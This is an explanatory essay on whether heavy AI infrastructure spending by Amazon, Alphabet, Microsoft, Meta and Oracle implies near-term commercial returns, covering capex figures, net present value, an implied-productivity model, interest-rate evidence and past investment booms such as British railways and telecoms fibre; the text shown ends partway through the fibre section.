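# Does Heavy Investment in AI Mean Commercial Returns Are Near? The Spending Race and Its Effect on Safety Testing

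## Who is spending, how much, and what counts as a payoff

Training and running large AI models takes buildings full of specialised chips, with substations to power them and equipment to cool them. Since 2024, a small group of American technology companies has been buying this infrastructure at a fast-rising rate. Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of the spending. The industry calls these five companies hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centres.

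Many people conclude from the amount being spent on AI that it will soon make money. The companies can see their own order books, work closely with the people who build the models, and are risking their shareholders' money. On this view, they would not spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year unless they expected to earn it back fairly soon.

Their investors are less sure. In a 2026 discussion that Alphabet published, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked the company's finance chief how she checks that the spending will bring enough revenue "in a reasonable amount of time". *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) described a growing number of warnings that spending far exceeds income. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that in late October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day and Amazon's about 7% after results that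 missed forecasts, despite strong demand for both companies' cloud services.

The question matters beyond the stock market because companies that have committed this much money and fear falling behind competitors have a reason to release new models quickly, perhaps before anyone has finished testing them for dangerous abilities.

### The sums

Capital expenditure is money that a company spends on things it will use for years, here mostly chips, data centres and power equipment. It does not include wages or electricity bills. In their June working paper, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) compiled most of the figures below from company filings and earnings announcements. Guidance is a company's public forecast of its own results. The autumn guidance column comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) for the first four companies and *Oracle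 Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026) for Oracle. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, June forecast | 2026, autumn guidance | 2027, estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
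| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle | 1,090 |

Oracle's latest guidance covers a different twelve months, so it can't be added directly to the other companies' figures. Using Oracle's June figure of $65 billion instead gives a five-company total for 2026 of roughly $785–805 billion, somewhat above what Wachter and Wachter expected. Oracle has exceeded its guidance before, spending $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 against guidance of $50 billion, according to The Next Web. Only Microsoft has cut its plans this autumn, by $5 billion, which it blamed on late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers.

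Spending almost doubled between 2025 and 2026 according to the June figures, but part of that increase comes from a change in reporting periods. The table uses companies' financial years up to 2025 and something close to calendar years afterwards. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 figures are eighteen months apart. Based on quarterly numbers in the same paper, Microsoft spent about $83 billion in calendar 2025. A similar correction for Oracle brings the five-company total for that year to around $410 billion, which makes the rise into 2026 a little over 80%. That fits Fitzgerald's count for the third quarter of 2026, when the four largest spenders spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

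Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' spending at 0.6% of American gross domestic product in 2022 and, on the June forecast, 2.4% in 2026. These percentages are approximate because the companies spend worldwide.

The 2027 column deserves less weight than the others. None of the five companies had given a figure for that year in an official filing, so Wachter and Wachter estimated each one from commitments already on record. For Microsoft, they looked at leases, mainly for data centres, that it had signed but not yet begun to use. These grew from $92.7 billion to $196.6 billion in nine months. For Amazon, they used, among other things, the computing capacity the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to take. Since then, Amazon has told investors to expect "meaningfully more" spending in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders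 will probably spend a trillion dollars, which is close to the table's $985 billion for them.

The companies also differ in what they count. "Capital expenditure" is a management term with no fixed definition in American accounting rules. Meta (2026) includes the principal it repays on certain leases. Oracle leaves out chips that its customers buy and install in its buildings, so its figure understates the equipment it runs. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery. Of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026, about $51 billion went to its cloud division, AWS. The table omits smaller builders. Elon Musk's xAI and four specialist firms that rent out AI computing, the largest being CoreWeave, together spent roughly $40 billion in 2025.

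### From the chipmaker to the customer

The money passes through a chain of companies. A chipmaker such as Nvidia sells processors to the owner of a data centre, who rents out the computing power. A model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents that power to train and run its models, then charges customers to use them. A customer might be a bank that pays for a system to write software or a person with a monthly subscription.

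Oracle delivered 131,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) to its campus at Abilene, Texas, in the three months to August 2026, according to 龙, in *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of the company's September earnings call. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. OpenAI pays Oracle rent, which it has to earn back from the people who use its models.

Chips are the largest expense. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) priced a data center campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs $2.2 billion, the grid connection and other power works cost $0.4 billion, and the computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, about two-thirds of the $8.2 billion total.

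Some companies work at several points in the AI supply chain. Alphabet, for example, designs its own AI chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells the results to businesses and the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not finance construction on this scale alone, so they rent capacity from the hyperscalers. The hyperscalers rent some of their buildings from outside investors.

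Adding up the industry's income can count the same money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays a developer $100, the developer pays $60 of it to a data-centre owner, and the owner spends $40 of that on chips. The three suppliers report a total of $200 in revenue, though only $100 came from outside the industry. Suppliers also get paid at different times. The chipmaker collects when it delivers, while the data-centre owner has to wait years for the rent, so the chipmaker can do very well before anyone knows whether the owner will. In the long run the final customers have to cover everyone's costs, but until they do, investors make up the difference.

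### Cash now, cost later

When a company buys a server, it pays right away but spreads the cost in its accounts over the server's useful life, which is the number of years it expects the server to earn money. The amount charged each year is called depreciation. A $60,000 server with a six-year life reduces reported profit by $10,000 a year.

A company can therefore report a healthy profit while more cash goes out than comes in. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet earned $26.2 billion for its shareholders, but its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Free cash flow is the cash from its operations, about $42 billion, less the $51.4 billion it spent on equipment and buildings. Roughly 65% of its technical spending went on servers and networking gear. Alphabet spreads the cost of this gear over about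 six years, so most of it has not yet been deducted from profit. If that 65% share applies to the whole $51.4 billion, Alphabet bought about $33 billion of this gear in the quarter, which will reduce profit by about $5.6 billion in each full year of use.

A run rate, which scales the revenue of a recent month or quarter up to a year, also needs care. Alphabet's chief executive spoke in October of a run rate of half a trillion dollars. Revenue in the quarter was $127.6 billion, and four times that is $510 billion. A run rate comes close to a year's revenue for a steady business, but for a fast-growing one it can be far above what the company has earned in any year so far. By Peck's figures, Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, and its run rate in the second quarter of 2026 was above $65 billion.

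### Four things called a payoff

People who argue about whether AI is "paying off" often have different things in mind.

Revenue is what customers pay. It shows that somebody wants the product at the price charged, and nothing about what it cost to supply.

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including depreciation. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was nearly twice its revenue. Google Cloud, Alphabet's cloud division, made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Operating profit is a better guide here than net income, which also includes gains and losses on investments. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% in that quarter, but its net income fell 24%, largely because shares it held in other companies had lost value.

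A return above the cost of capital is a harder test. Money tied up in servers could have earned something elsewhere, and the people who supply it want compensation for waiting and for the chance of losing it. The yearly return they require is the cost of capital. Used to convert future money into today's money, it becomes the discount rate. At a discount rate of 15%, $115 due in a year is worth $100 now. Net present value applies this to a whole project:

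NPV = −C + F₁/(1 + r) + F₂/(1 + r)² + … + Fₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here C is the cost today, F₁ to Fₙ are the cash the project brings in each year after running costs, r is the discount rate and n is the useful life in years. A positive result means the project earns more than its cost of capital, which is the return investors could expect elsewhere at the same risk.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers that last five years and have no resale value. It rents them out for $40 million a year and pays $14 million a year for power, staff and repairs, which leaves $26 million in cash. After $20 million of depreciation, it reports an operating profit of $6 million a year. Over five years it collects $130 million in cash, but at 15%, the rate that Wachter and Wachter assume for AI equipment, that cash is worth only about $87 million today. The net present value is minus $13 million, so shareholders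 are worse off than if they had put the money into something else equally risky, even though the company reports a profit every year. Even at 10% the project falls short by a little over $1 million. To break even at 15%, the servers would have to bring in almost $30 million a year after running costs, or last more than six years at the present rent.

The last meaning of "payoff" is a gain to the whole economy, which gets more or better goods and services from the same labour and materials, regardless of who benefits. This gain can be larger or smaller than the owners' returns. If competition pushes the price of AI down to what it costs to run, customers gain, but the companies that paid for the chips may never recover their money. A company can also profit by taking advertising sales from a rival, with little gain to anyone else.

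This measure is hard to interpret because building a data centre adds to gross domestic product even if the data centre never recovers its cost. Wachter and Wachter attribute about a fifth of American growth over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI investment, while Van Nieuwerburgh attributes essentially all of that quarter's growth to it. Both estimates cover only the spending, not what people later gain from using the equipment.

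### How soon is "near"

Here, a payoff is near if it arrives within the useful life of the equipment the money bought. For a company, that means earning a return above the cost of capital before the chips wear out or newer ones make them uneconomic. A fixed cutoff of two or ten years would be arbitrary, whereas the useful life is the period in which a particular purchase has to earn its money back.

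Estimates of a server's useful life range from about four to six years. Alphabet uses six and Meta five and a half. Amazon raised its estimate to six in 2024, then cut it back to five for some equipment, citing the pace of AI development. Wachter and Wachter assume four in their calculations. Buildings last much longer, from seven to 40 years in Alphabet's accounts, but equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI campus. A server that starts work at the end of 2026 therefore has until between 2030 and 2032 to earn back its cost.

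Each year's purchases have their own limited lifespan, which makes some company forecasts harder to interpret than they look. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that AWS could reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Late in that period, most of the servers Amazon bought in 2026 will be out of use, and the revenue will have to pay for their replacements.

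## The case that investment shows returns are near

Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or want from what they pay for rather than what they say. A company that orders $50 billion of servers loses the money if the customers don't come, so the order is better evidence of what the company expects than an executive's praise for AI in an interview, which puts no money at risk.

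The argument needs five premises:

1. The companies know more about demand for AI than outsiders do, because they see their customers' orders, usage and renewals.
2. They are risking their own capital, and a large mistake would destroy much of their value.
3. They try to earn at least their cost of capital, and they are competent enough that their forecasts are usually not far off.
4. They have no other strong reason to spend this much.
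5. Most of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete within about four to six years, so buying it makes sense only if the returns come within that time.

If all five hold, the companies expect to earn their money back soon, and they are probably right.

The companies have signed large contracts for future business. According to filings that Wachter and Wachter collected, Microsoft's business customers had contracted for $627 billion of undelivered services by March 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Oracle reported $553 billion, more than four times its earlier figure, and Google Cloud reported $460 billion. But the companies publish these totals, so sceptical investors have seen them too. Outsiders can't see the details, such as how heavily each customer uses the service and which ones plan to renew. The argument depends on this private information being encouraging.

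The companies' competence as investors is harder to establish. In a June 2026 call, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter said the largest American companies had allocated their capital quite successfully over the past twenty years or so. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, disagreed because he thought they had stayed big mainly by buying competitors. He cited Meta's spending on the metaverse as an example of their own large projects going badly.

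### From spending to a number

Wachter and Wachter turned the argument into a calculation. They start from a standard rule about investment. A company keeps buying equipment as long as the next dollar's worth earns more than it costs to own. It stops buying when

expected yearly earnings on the last dollar of equipment = required return + depreciation

Wachter and Wachter take their required return, the 15% cost of capital, from research by the fund manager Vanguard. They assume that equipment lasts four years, which corresponds to depreciation of 25% a year. The last dollar spent on AI equipment therefore has to bring in 40 cents a year after running costs to reach a net present value of zero.

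Each extra server earns less than the one before, because the company serves its most valuable uses first. The model expresses this as

α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

where K is the stock of equipment, z is productivity, r is the required return, δ is depreciation and α, set at one third, is the share of output that goes to the owners of the equipment. If r and δ stay the same, z/K must stay the same too. A company whose productivity doubles will therefore want twice as much equipment. Wachter and Wachter run this backwards: they look at how much equipment the companies are buying and work out how large a rise in productivity would justify it.

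In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If that was just enough to replace the quarter of their equipment that wore out that year, their starting stock was worth 155/0.25 = $620 billion. Their spending from 2024 to 2027, using the June forecast for 2026 and the estimate for 2027, totals 226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090 = $2,452 billion.

Now suppose that productivity rose by a factor m shortly before 2024. The companies would want to increase their stock from $620 billion to m times $620 billion. In the simplest version of the model they do this in the first year, while also replacing what wears out that year. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. This gives

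2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m)

m = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

In dollars, about $1,050 billion of the total pays for additional equipment and about $1,400 billion replaces equipment that wears out along the way.

So the spending makes sense if the companies' AI business becomes 2.7 times as productive. By the 40-cent rule, their equipment would then have to bring in about $670 billion a year after running costs, up from about $250 billion at the start. This productivity gain applies only to these companies' AI business, which Wachter and Wachter estimate made up about 3% of the economy before the boom.

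### How much the inputs matter

The table applies the same method to different inputs. Wachter and Wachter calculated the first two rows; the rest are new calculations.

| Inputs | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|
| Original calculation, four-year life | 2.7 times |
| Depreciation of 15%, to allow for long-lived buildings | 2.2 times |
| Six-year life | 2.3 times |
| Three-year life | 3.0 times |
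| Only half of 2022 spending was for AI, and the other half continues unchanged | 4.4 times |
| 2026 spending of $795 billion, in line with autumn guidance | 2.7 times |
| No 2027 spending included, and one less year of replacement | 2.0 times |
| Required return falls from 15% to 10% during the boom | 2.2 times |

A longer equipment life lowers the answer because the same $155 billion of replacement in 2022 then implies a larger starting stock. At 15% depreciation, for example, the starting stock is $1,033 billion and the calculation becomes (2,452/1,033 + 0.85)/1.45. The original starting stock is probably too high, since the 2022 figure includes Amazon's warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

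The 2027 estimate supplies 44% of the total, although it is the least certain of the yearly figures. Wachter and Wachter's formula puts the whole expansion in 2024, but most of the money comes later, so less of the new equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027 than the formula implies. If the starting stock loses a quarter of its value each year and the companies add each year's actual or forecast purchases, they end 2027 with about $2,160 billion of equipment, 3.5 times what they started with. In slides about the paper, Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for versions that place the expansion later.

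The exact figure of 2.7 is therefore sensitive to the inputs, but all of these versions imply that the companies' AI business must become at least about twice as productive. Reasonable changes to the inputs don't make the required improvement small, so a more sceptical reader would have to reject the assumption that the companies are investing sensibly.

### Where "near" comes from

The 40-cent rule makes the returns urgent. Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of 5% and depreciation of 7% for the rest of the economy, so a dollar of ordinary capital needs to earn only 12 cents a year. AI equipment has to earn more than three times as much. The factor of 2.7 isn't tied to a date, and it doesn't depend on the 15% required return as long as that return is the same before and after the rise in productivity.

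A delay in revenue matters more when equipment has a short life. Suppose a $100 server works for four years and then has no value. At a 15% discount rate, it has to bring in $35 a year after running costs to break even. (The model's figure is $40 because, in the model, equipment loses a quarter of its remaining value every year instead of working at full capacity until it stops.) If paying customers arrive two years late, the server has to earn about $81 in each of its last two years. A $100 building with a 20-year life would need about $16 a year without the delay and $22 with it.

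The argument is strongest for chips, which have a short useful life. A company that expected profits to arrive in 2034 would do better to wait and buy newer chips in 2032 or 2033. Buying chips in 2026 suggests that a company expects to use them profitably before about 2031. The inference is weaker for long-lived assets such as land, buildings and grid connections, and for purchases meant to keep customers from going to a rival.

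The calculation doesn't test the timing, though. Wachter and Wachter assume that productivity had already jumped before 2024 and that the companies have been catching up since. In the June call, Jessica Wachter said the 2.7-fold increase should arrive by 2030, but that it might come in 2028 or 2034. If it came in 2034, servers bought in 2026 would be out of use, so the increase would come too late to repay that year's spending even if she were right about the technology.

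Productivity statistics are also inconclusive. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in July that investment in general-purpose technologies, which many industries eventually use, as with electricity, is typically high before productivity gains can be measured. This would explain why the boom appears in investment data and not yet in productivity data, but it is also a reason to doubt that returns are near. Wachter and Wachter themselves mention that electrification took about 40 years to spread from the power industry to manufacturing and services.

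### The growth scenarios

Wachter and Wachter estimate one jump in productivity, then ask what would happen if there were more of the same size. They allow for one possible jump in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50% probability.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | AI sector's share of output | GDP added by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
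| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

The last column assumes that the companies have finished adjusting their equipment to each jump. The probability-weighted average gain in GDP from AI is about 26%, and more than half of that comes from the singularity scenario.

Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump happens, so these probabilities aren't forecasts in the usual sense. More importantly, the first 2.7-fold jump happens in all three scenarios, and their probabilities add up to 100%. The table therefore excludes the possibility that the companies have misjudged demand, and it can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Jessica Wachter said in the call that an outcome worse than the moderate scenario was possible but unlikely.

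Even the moderate scenario is higher than some other estimates. It adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth from 2024 to 2030, which she compared with the information technology boom of the 1990s. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how many work tasks AI could do more cheaply, and he expected it to raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. AI has become much more capable since then, but Wachter and Wachter say their figures also exceed task-based estimates that use more recent data. If the lower estimates are close to correct, the companies are building far too much.

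### What managers believe and whether they are right

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method finds the productivity gain managers believe has occurred, and that the managers may be wrong. They cite the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, when companies built more than customers then wanted. When an audience member on the June call suggested that the paper simply assumes the investments are rational, Jessica Wachter agreed. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* similarly calls the spending a good measure of what AI firms believe, but notes how many assumptions the calculation requires.

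The calculation therefore can't show that the companies are right, because it starts from the assumption that the spending is worthwhile and works out what else would have to be true. A larger budget requires a larger productivity gain, which could equally be a reason to doubt the budget.

The spending can still count as evidence that returns are near, but its strength depends on how much more likely companies are to spend this much if returns are near than if they are not. Most of the disagreement about this argument is about that ratio. Someone who starts out thinking that near returns are as likely as not should raise the probability to 80% if the ratio is four. If optimism or fear of rivals would lead companies to spend almost as much anyway, the ratio might be only 1.25, and the probability would rise to 56%.

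If executives expect the government to rescue them, they may invest for a lower return, so their spending would imply a smaller productivity gain. The model leaves this out, as Jessica Wachter confirmed. Market power has the opposite effect. A company that holds back capacity to keep prices high invests less for any given productivity gain, so the gain behind a given amount of spending would be larger than 2.7 times.

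The companies may all be building for the same customers, whom only one of them can win. Each budget could then make sense by itself while the total is far too high. Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor.

| Company | 2022 spending, $ billion | 2024–27 spending, $ billion | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
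| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 times |

One or two extreme budgets do not explain the overall figure, since even Amazon, which has the lowest number, needs its productivity to double. Oracle's number is so high largely because it spent very little in 2022.

This only partly answers the charge of overinvestment. The overall figure of 2.7 is an average of the five company figures, weighted by their 2022 spending, so the company figures were bound to fall around it. They also don't distinguish better technology from a larger share of the market. Oracle might expect its equipment to become six times as productive, or it might expect to take customers from Amazon. The five companies can't all take customers from one another, although they can all benefit from better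 technology. Wachter and Wachter accept that if some of the companies fail, less equipment will remain in use and the paper's growth estimates will be too high.

### What long-term interest rates suggest

Bond investors also bet money on their beliefs, and most of them don't build data centres. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that these investors' behaviour can help forecast advanced AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Both beliefs should push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

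A simple version of the relationship is

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg + λ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time and λ is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters. If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% a year raises the real rate by six percentage points.

Nothing like that has happened. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post, they observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong. In May 2026, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter. In March 2026, Halperin was still being asked why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates, in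 Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

Low rates are evidence against very fast growth in the near future, but they are much weaker evidence about whether Microsoft will recover the cost of its servers, because a company can earn a good return without making the whole country much richer. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the moderate scenario raises the risk-free interest rate by only about 0.2 percentage points at a middling level of risk aversion. Even the singularity scenario raises it by only about half a point, because uncertainty about the future makes people save more, which offsets much of the effect of faster growth. The rise is larger when investors are less risk-averse. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a different objection, that economic growth can take different forms. In some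 economic models, growth that brings a wider variety of goods can leave real rates flat.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at changes in rates instead of their level. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The simple theory predicts that long-term yields would rise if investors took a release as a sign of faster growth. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They also fell in the 2025 version of the paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024.

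To check whether this was luck, they compared the results with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Over a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. Over a window twice as long, the figure was 13%, which is weak evidence. They also divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

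Bond investors seem to react to AI progress, but it isn't clear why. In the simplest model, the average release either lowered investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the growth effect would add up to almost 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including that gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of the money and push up bond prices, or that AI may threaten the incomes of people who hold safe bonds.

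Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more optimistic explanation. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion. On this explanation, lower yields could mean that investors expect more growth. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

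Whether people can freely use a model may matter too. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones. That is hard to explain if investors care only about models' capabilities. Federal Reserve policymakers are also still debating what AI means for interest rates (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026).

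The prediction most relevant to company spending is that profitable new uses for capital should make companies compete for funds and push interest rates up. Yields instead fell around AI releases, although other forces could have hidden the effect. Share prices don't help much, because Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 index of large American companies and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they would have around randomly chosen dates. The market evidence is compatible with profitable AI companies but gives little independent support to the claim that their returns are near.

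### What usually follows heavy investment

A more direct way to check the inference is also available: seeing how companies have done after sharply raising their investment. In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (2004), Titman, Wei and Xie compared American companies' capital expenditure with their own average over the previous three years. Companies with large increases later earned lower share returns than comparable companies. In *Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2008), Cooper, Gulen and Schill ranked companies by growth in total assets and found a similar pattern among both large and small companies.

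Today's increase is very large by the measure that Titman, Wei and Xie used. The June forecast of $755 billion for 2026 is three times the five companies' average for 2023 to 2025. They also found that the negative effect was stronger for companies with plenty of cash and little debt, whose managers had more freedom to spend. The effect was significant only in periods when hostile takeovers were less common. Several of today's big spenders began the boom with large cash flows, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so no outsider could take over the company to stop its spending.

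These studies don't show that the projects lost money, because a share price already reflects what investors expect. A company can earn a good profit on a new factory and still disappoint shareholders who had hoped for a better one. The pattern could also arise because investors were willing to accept lower returns, which makes more projects worth building. If that is happening now, part of the AI spending reflects cheaper capital rather than better technology. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a fall in the required return from 15% to 10% would by itself justify about 22% more equipment, which would lower the implied productivity gain from 2.7 to 2.2 times. They think, however, that the required return has, if anything, gone up.

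The studies also cover thousands of mostly ordinary companies, so their averages may be a poor guide to five giants investing in the same new technology. Still, they don't support the idea that a jump in spending is good news for shareholders. On average, investors who bought shares in the companies expanding fastest did worse than those who bought shares in companies that held back.

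## The case from past investment booms

Most of the companies in those studies were expanding ordinary businesses. AI spending is more like earlier booms in which investors paid for a whole new kind of infrastructure at once. In several of these booms, investors correctly predicted that the technology would change the economy but misjudged how soon, or who would make money from it. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that it is "very hard to get the timing right with these big buildouts", even when they turn out to be productive.

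If that is the usual pattern, heavy spending is decent evidence that AI will matter, but it gives little reason to expect the companies now paying for it to earn their money back in time.

### British railways in the 1840s

Railways were already a proven business when Britain's Railway Mania began. They took in £6 million in 1845, more than 1% of GDP, and some lines had paid dividends of 10% for years. Parliament had to approve each new line because the companies needed the power to make landowners sell. It authorised 91 miles in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, not far below the national government's entire budget, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts peak railway investment at over 7% of GDP.

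To estimate what a new railway line would earn, promoters hired "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already moving along the route by road and canal. This method predicted revenues very well in the 1830s but did much worse in the 1840s, partly because it did not properly account for competition between railways. Almost nobody at the time added up what all the lines together would have to earn. Odlyzko calculates in retrospect that investors were implicitly expecting the industry's revenue to reach about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, which would have been over 10% of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

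Railways also cost more to build than planned. Promoters typically promised that a mile of railway would cost £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that costs were 50% to 100% higher and that most of the new lines earned between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile. So investors expected yearly revenue, before running expenses, of 10% of the construction cost and got between 2.5% and 5%.

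An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë and her sisters had put most of a small inheritance into one line, whose shares were issued at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20. Well-run older companies suffered too, because they had joined the boom by building branches and buying other lines. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, turned out to have stolen from his shareholders, but Odlyzko thinks accounting fraud only hid the poor returns for a while.

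Construction went on long after the optimism had gone. Parliament authorised just eight miles in 1850, yet the companies spent more on building that year than in any year before 1845. They had already put so much into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return was better than abandoning them for nothing. If a line costs £35,000 a mile and the company has already spent £25,000, finishing it makes sense as long as each completed mile will be worth more than the remaining £10,000. High spending late in a boom may therefore be poor evidence that the whole project will pay. The same applies to a half-built data centre, although the servers usually go in last, so a company that has lost confidence can still decide not to order them.

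The traffic did come eventually. Railway revenue passed £60 million in the 1870s and reached £109 million in 1905. The network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, close to the size enthusiasts had expected it to reach by 1850. The lawyers who fought over routes in Parliament did well from the start, but in the longer run railway users gained the most. Before the lines opened, coal could cost twice as much a dozen miles from the mine as at the pit.

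In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked three people who have studied the railway mania closely about the popular view that investors lost their money but Britain got its railways. They were less positive about the outcome. A better-planned network could have done the same job for less money. Historians also disagree about how irrational the investors were, because dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices reasonably well. That does more to justify the investors' trading than the decision to triple the network's length in a few years.

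### Electrification

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, and the technology worked. But in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about another twenty years to reach half. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), asked why adoption took so long.

Much of his answer concerns factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a big motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but changed little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory then no longer needed a structure heavy enough to hold up the shafts. It could spread out on one floor with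 the machines in the order of the work, and one section could stop without stopping the rest. That usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked. They also needed cheaper electricity and engineers who had learned to design such a factory.

The gains were large when they arrived. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half the difference.

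Electrification had no single year of frantic investment like 1847. Van Nieuwerburgh puts investment at an average of 1.1% of American GDP between 1905 and 1925. Investors did not rely on any one forecast as specific as the traffic takers' tables. They correctly expected electricity to replace steam, but anyone who expected this to transform factory output within ten years of Edison's power station was about thirty years too early.

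Electricity's pioneers did not do especially well. Edison lost control of his electrical business in the merger that created General Electric in 1892. George Westinghouse backed alternating current, which became the standard, but his company still went into receivership in 1907. Factories that rebuilt gained a great deal, as did households once electricity became cheap. The heaviest losses came much later and had little to do with a lack of customers. Holding companies had borrowed heavily to buy local utilities, and 53 of them, with $1.7 billion of securities outstanding, failed between 1929 and 1936.

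### American telecoms and fibre

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre to carry internet traffic. The industry's investment peaked at roughly $120 billion in 2000, a little over 1% of GDP. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance networks alone cost on the order of $100 billion.

The builders widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, were still making similar claims in talks in 2000. Traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but for most of the boom it doubled roughly once a year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than twelvefold in a year and about 310,000-fold in five years, compared with 32-fold in five years if it doubles annually. No company built enough fibre for the higher figure, but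 people who believed it could justify building almost any amount.

Doubling every year is very fast growth, but the builders still went bankrupt. Equipment makers had found ways to send far more data down each strand of fibre, which added capacity without new cable and drove prices down.

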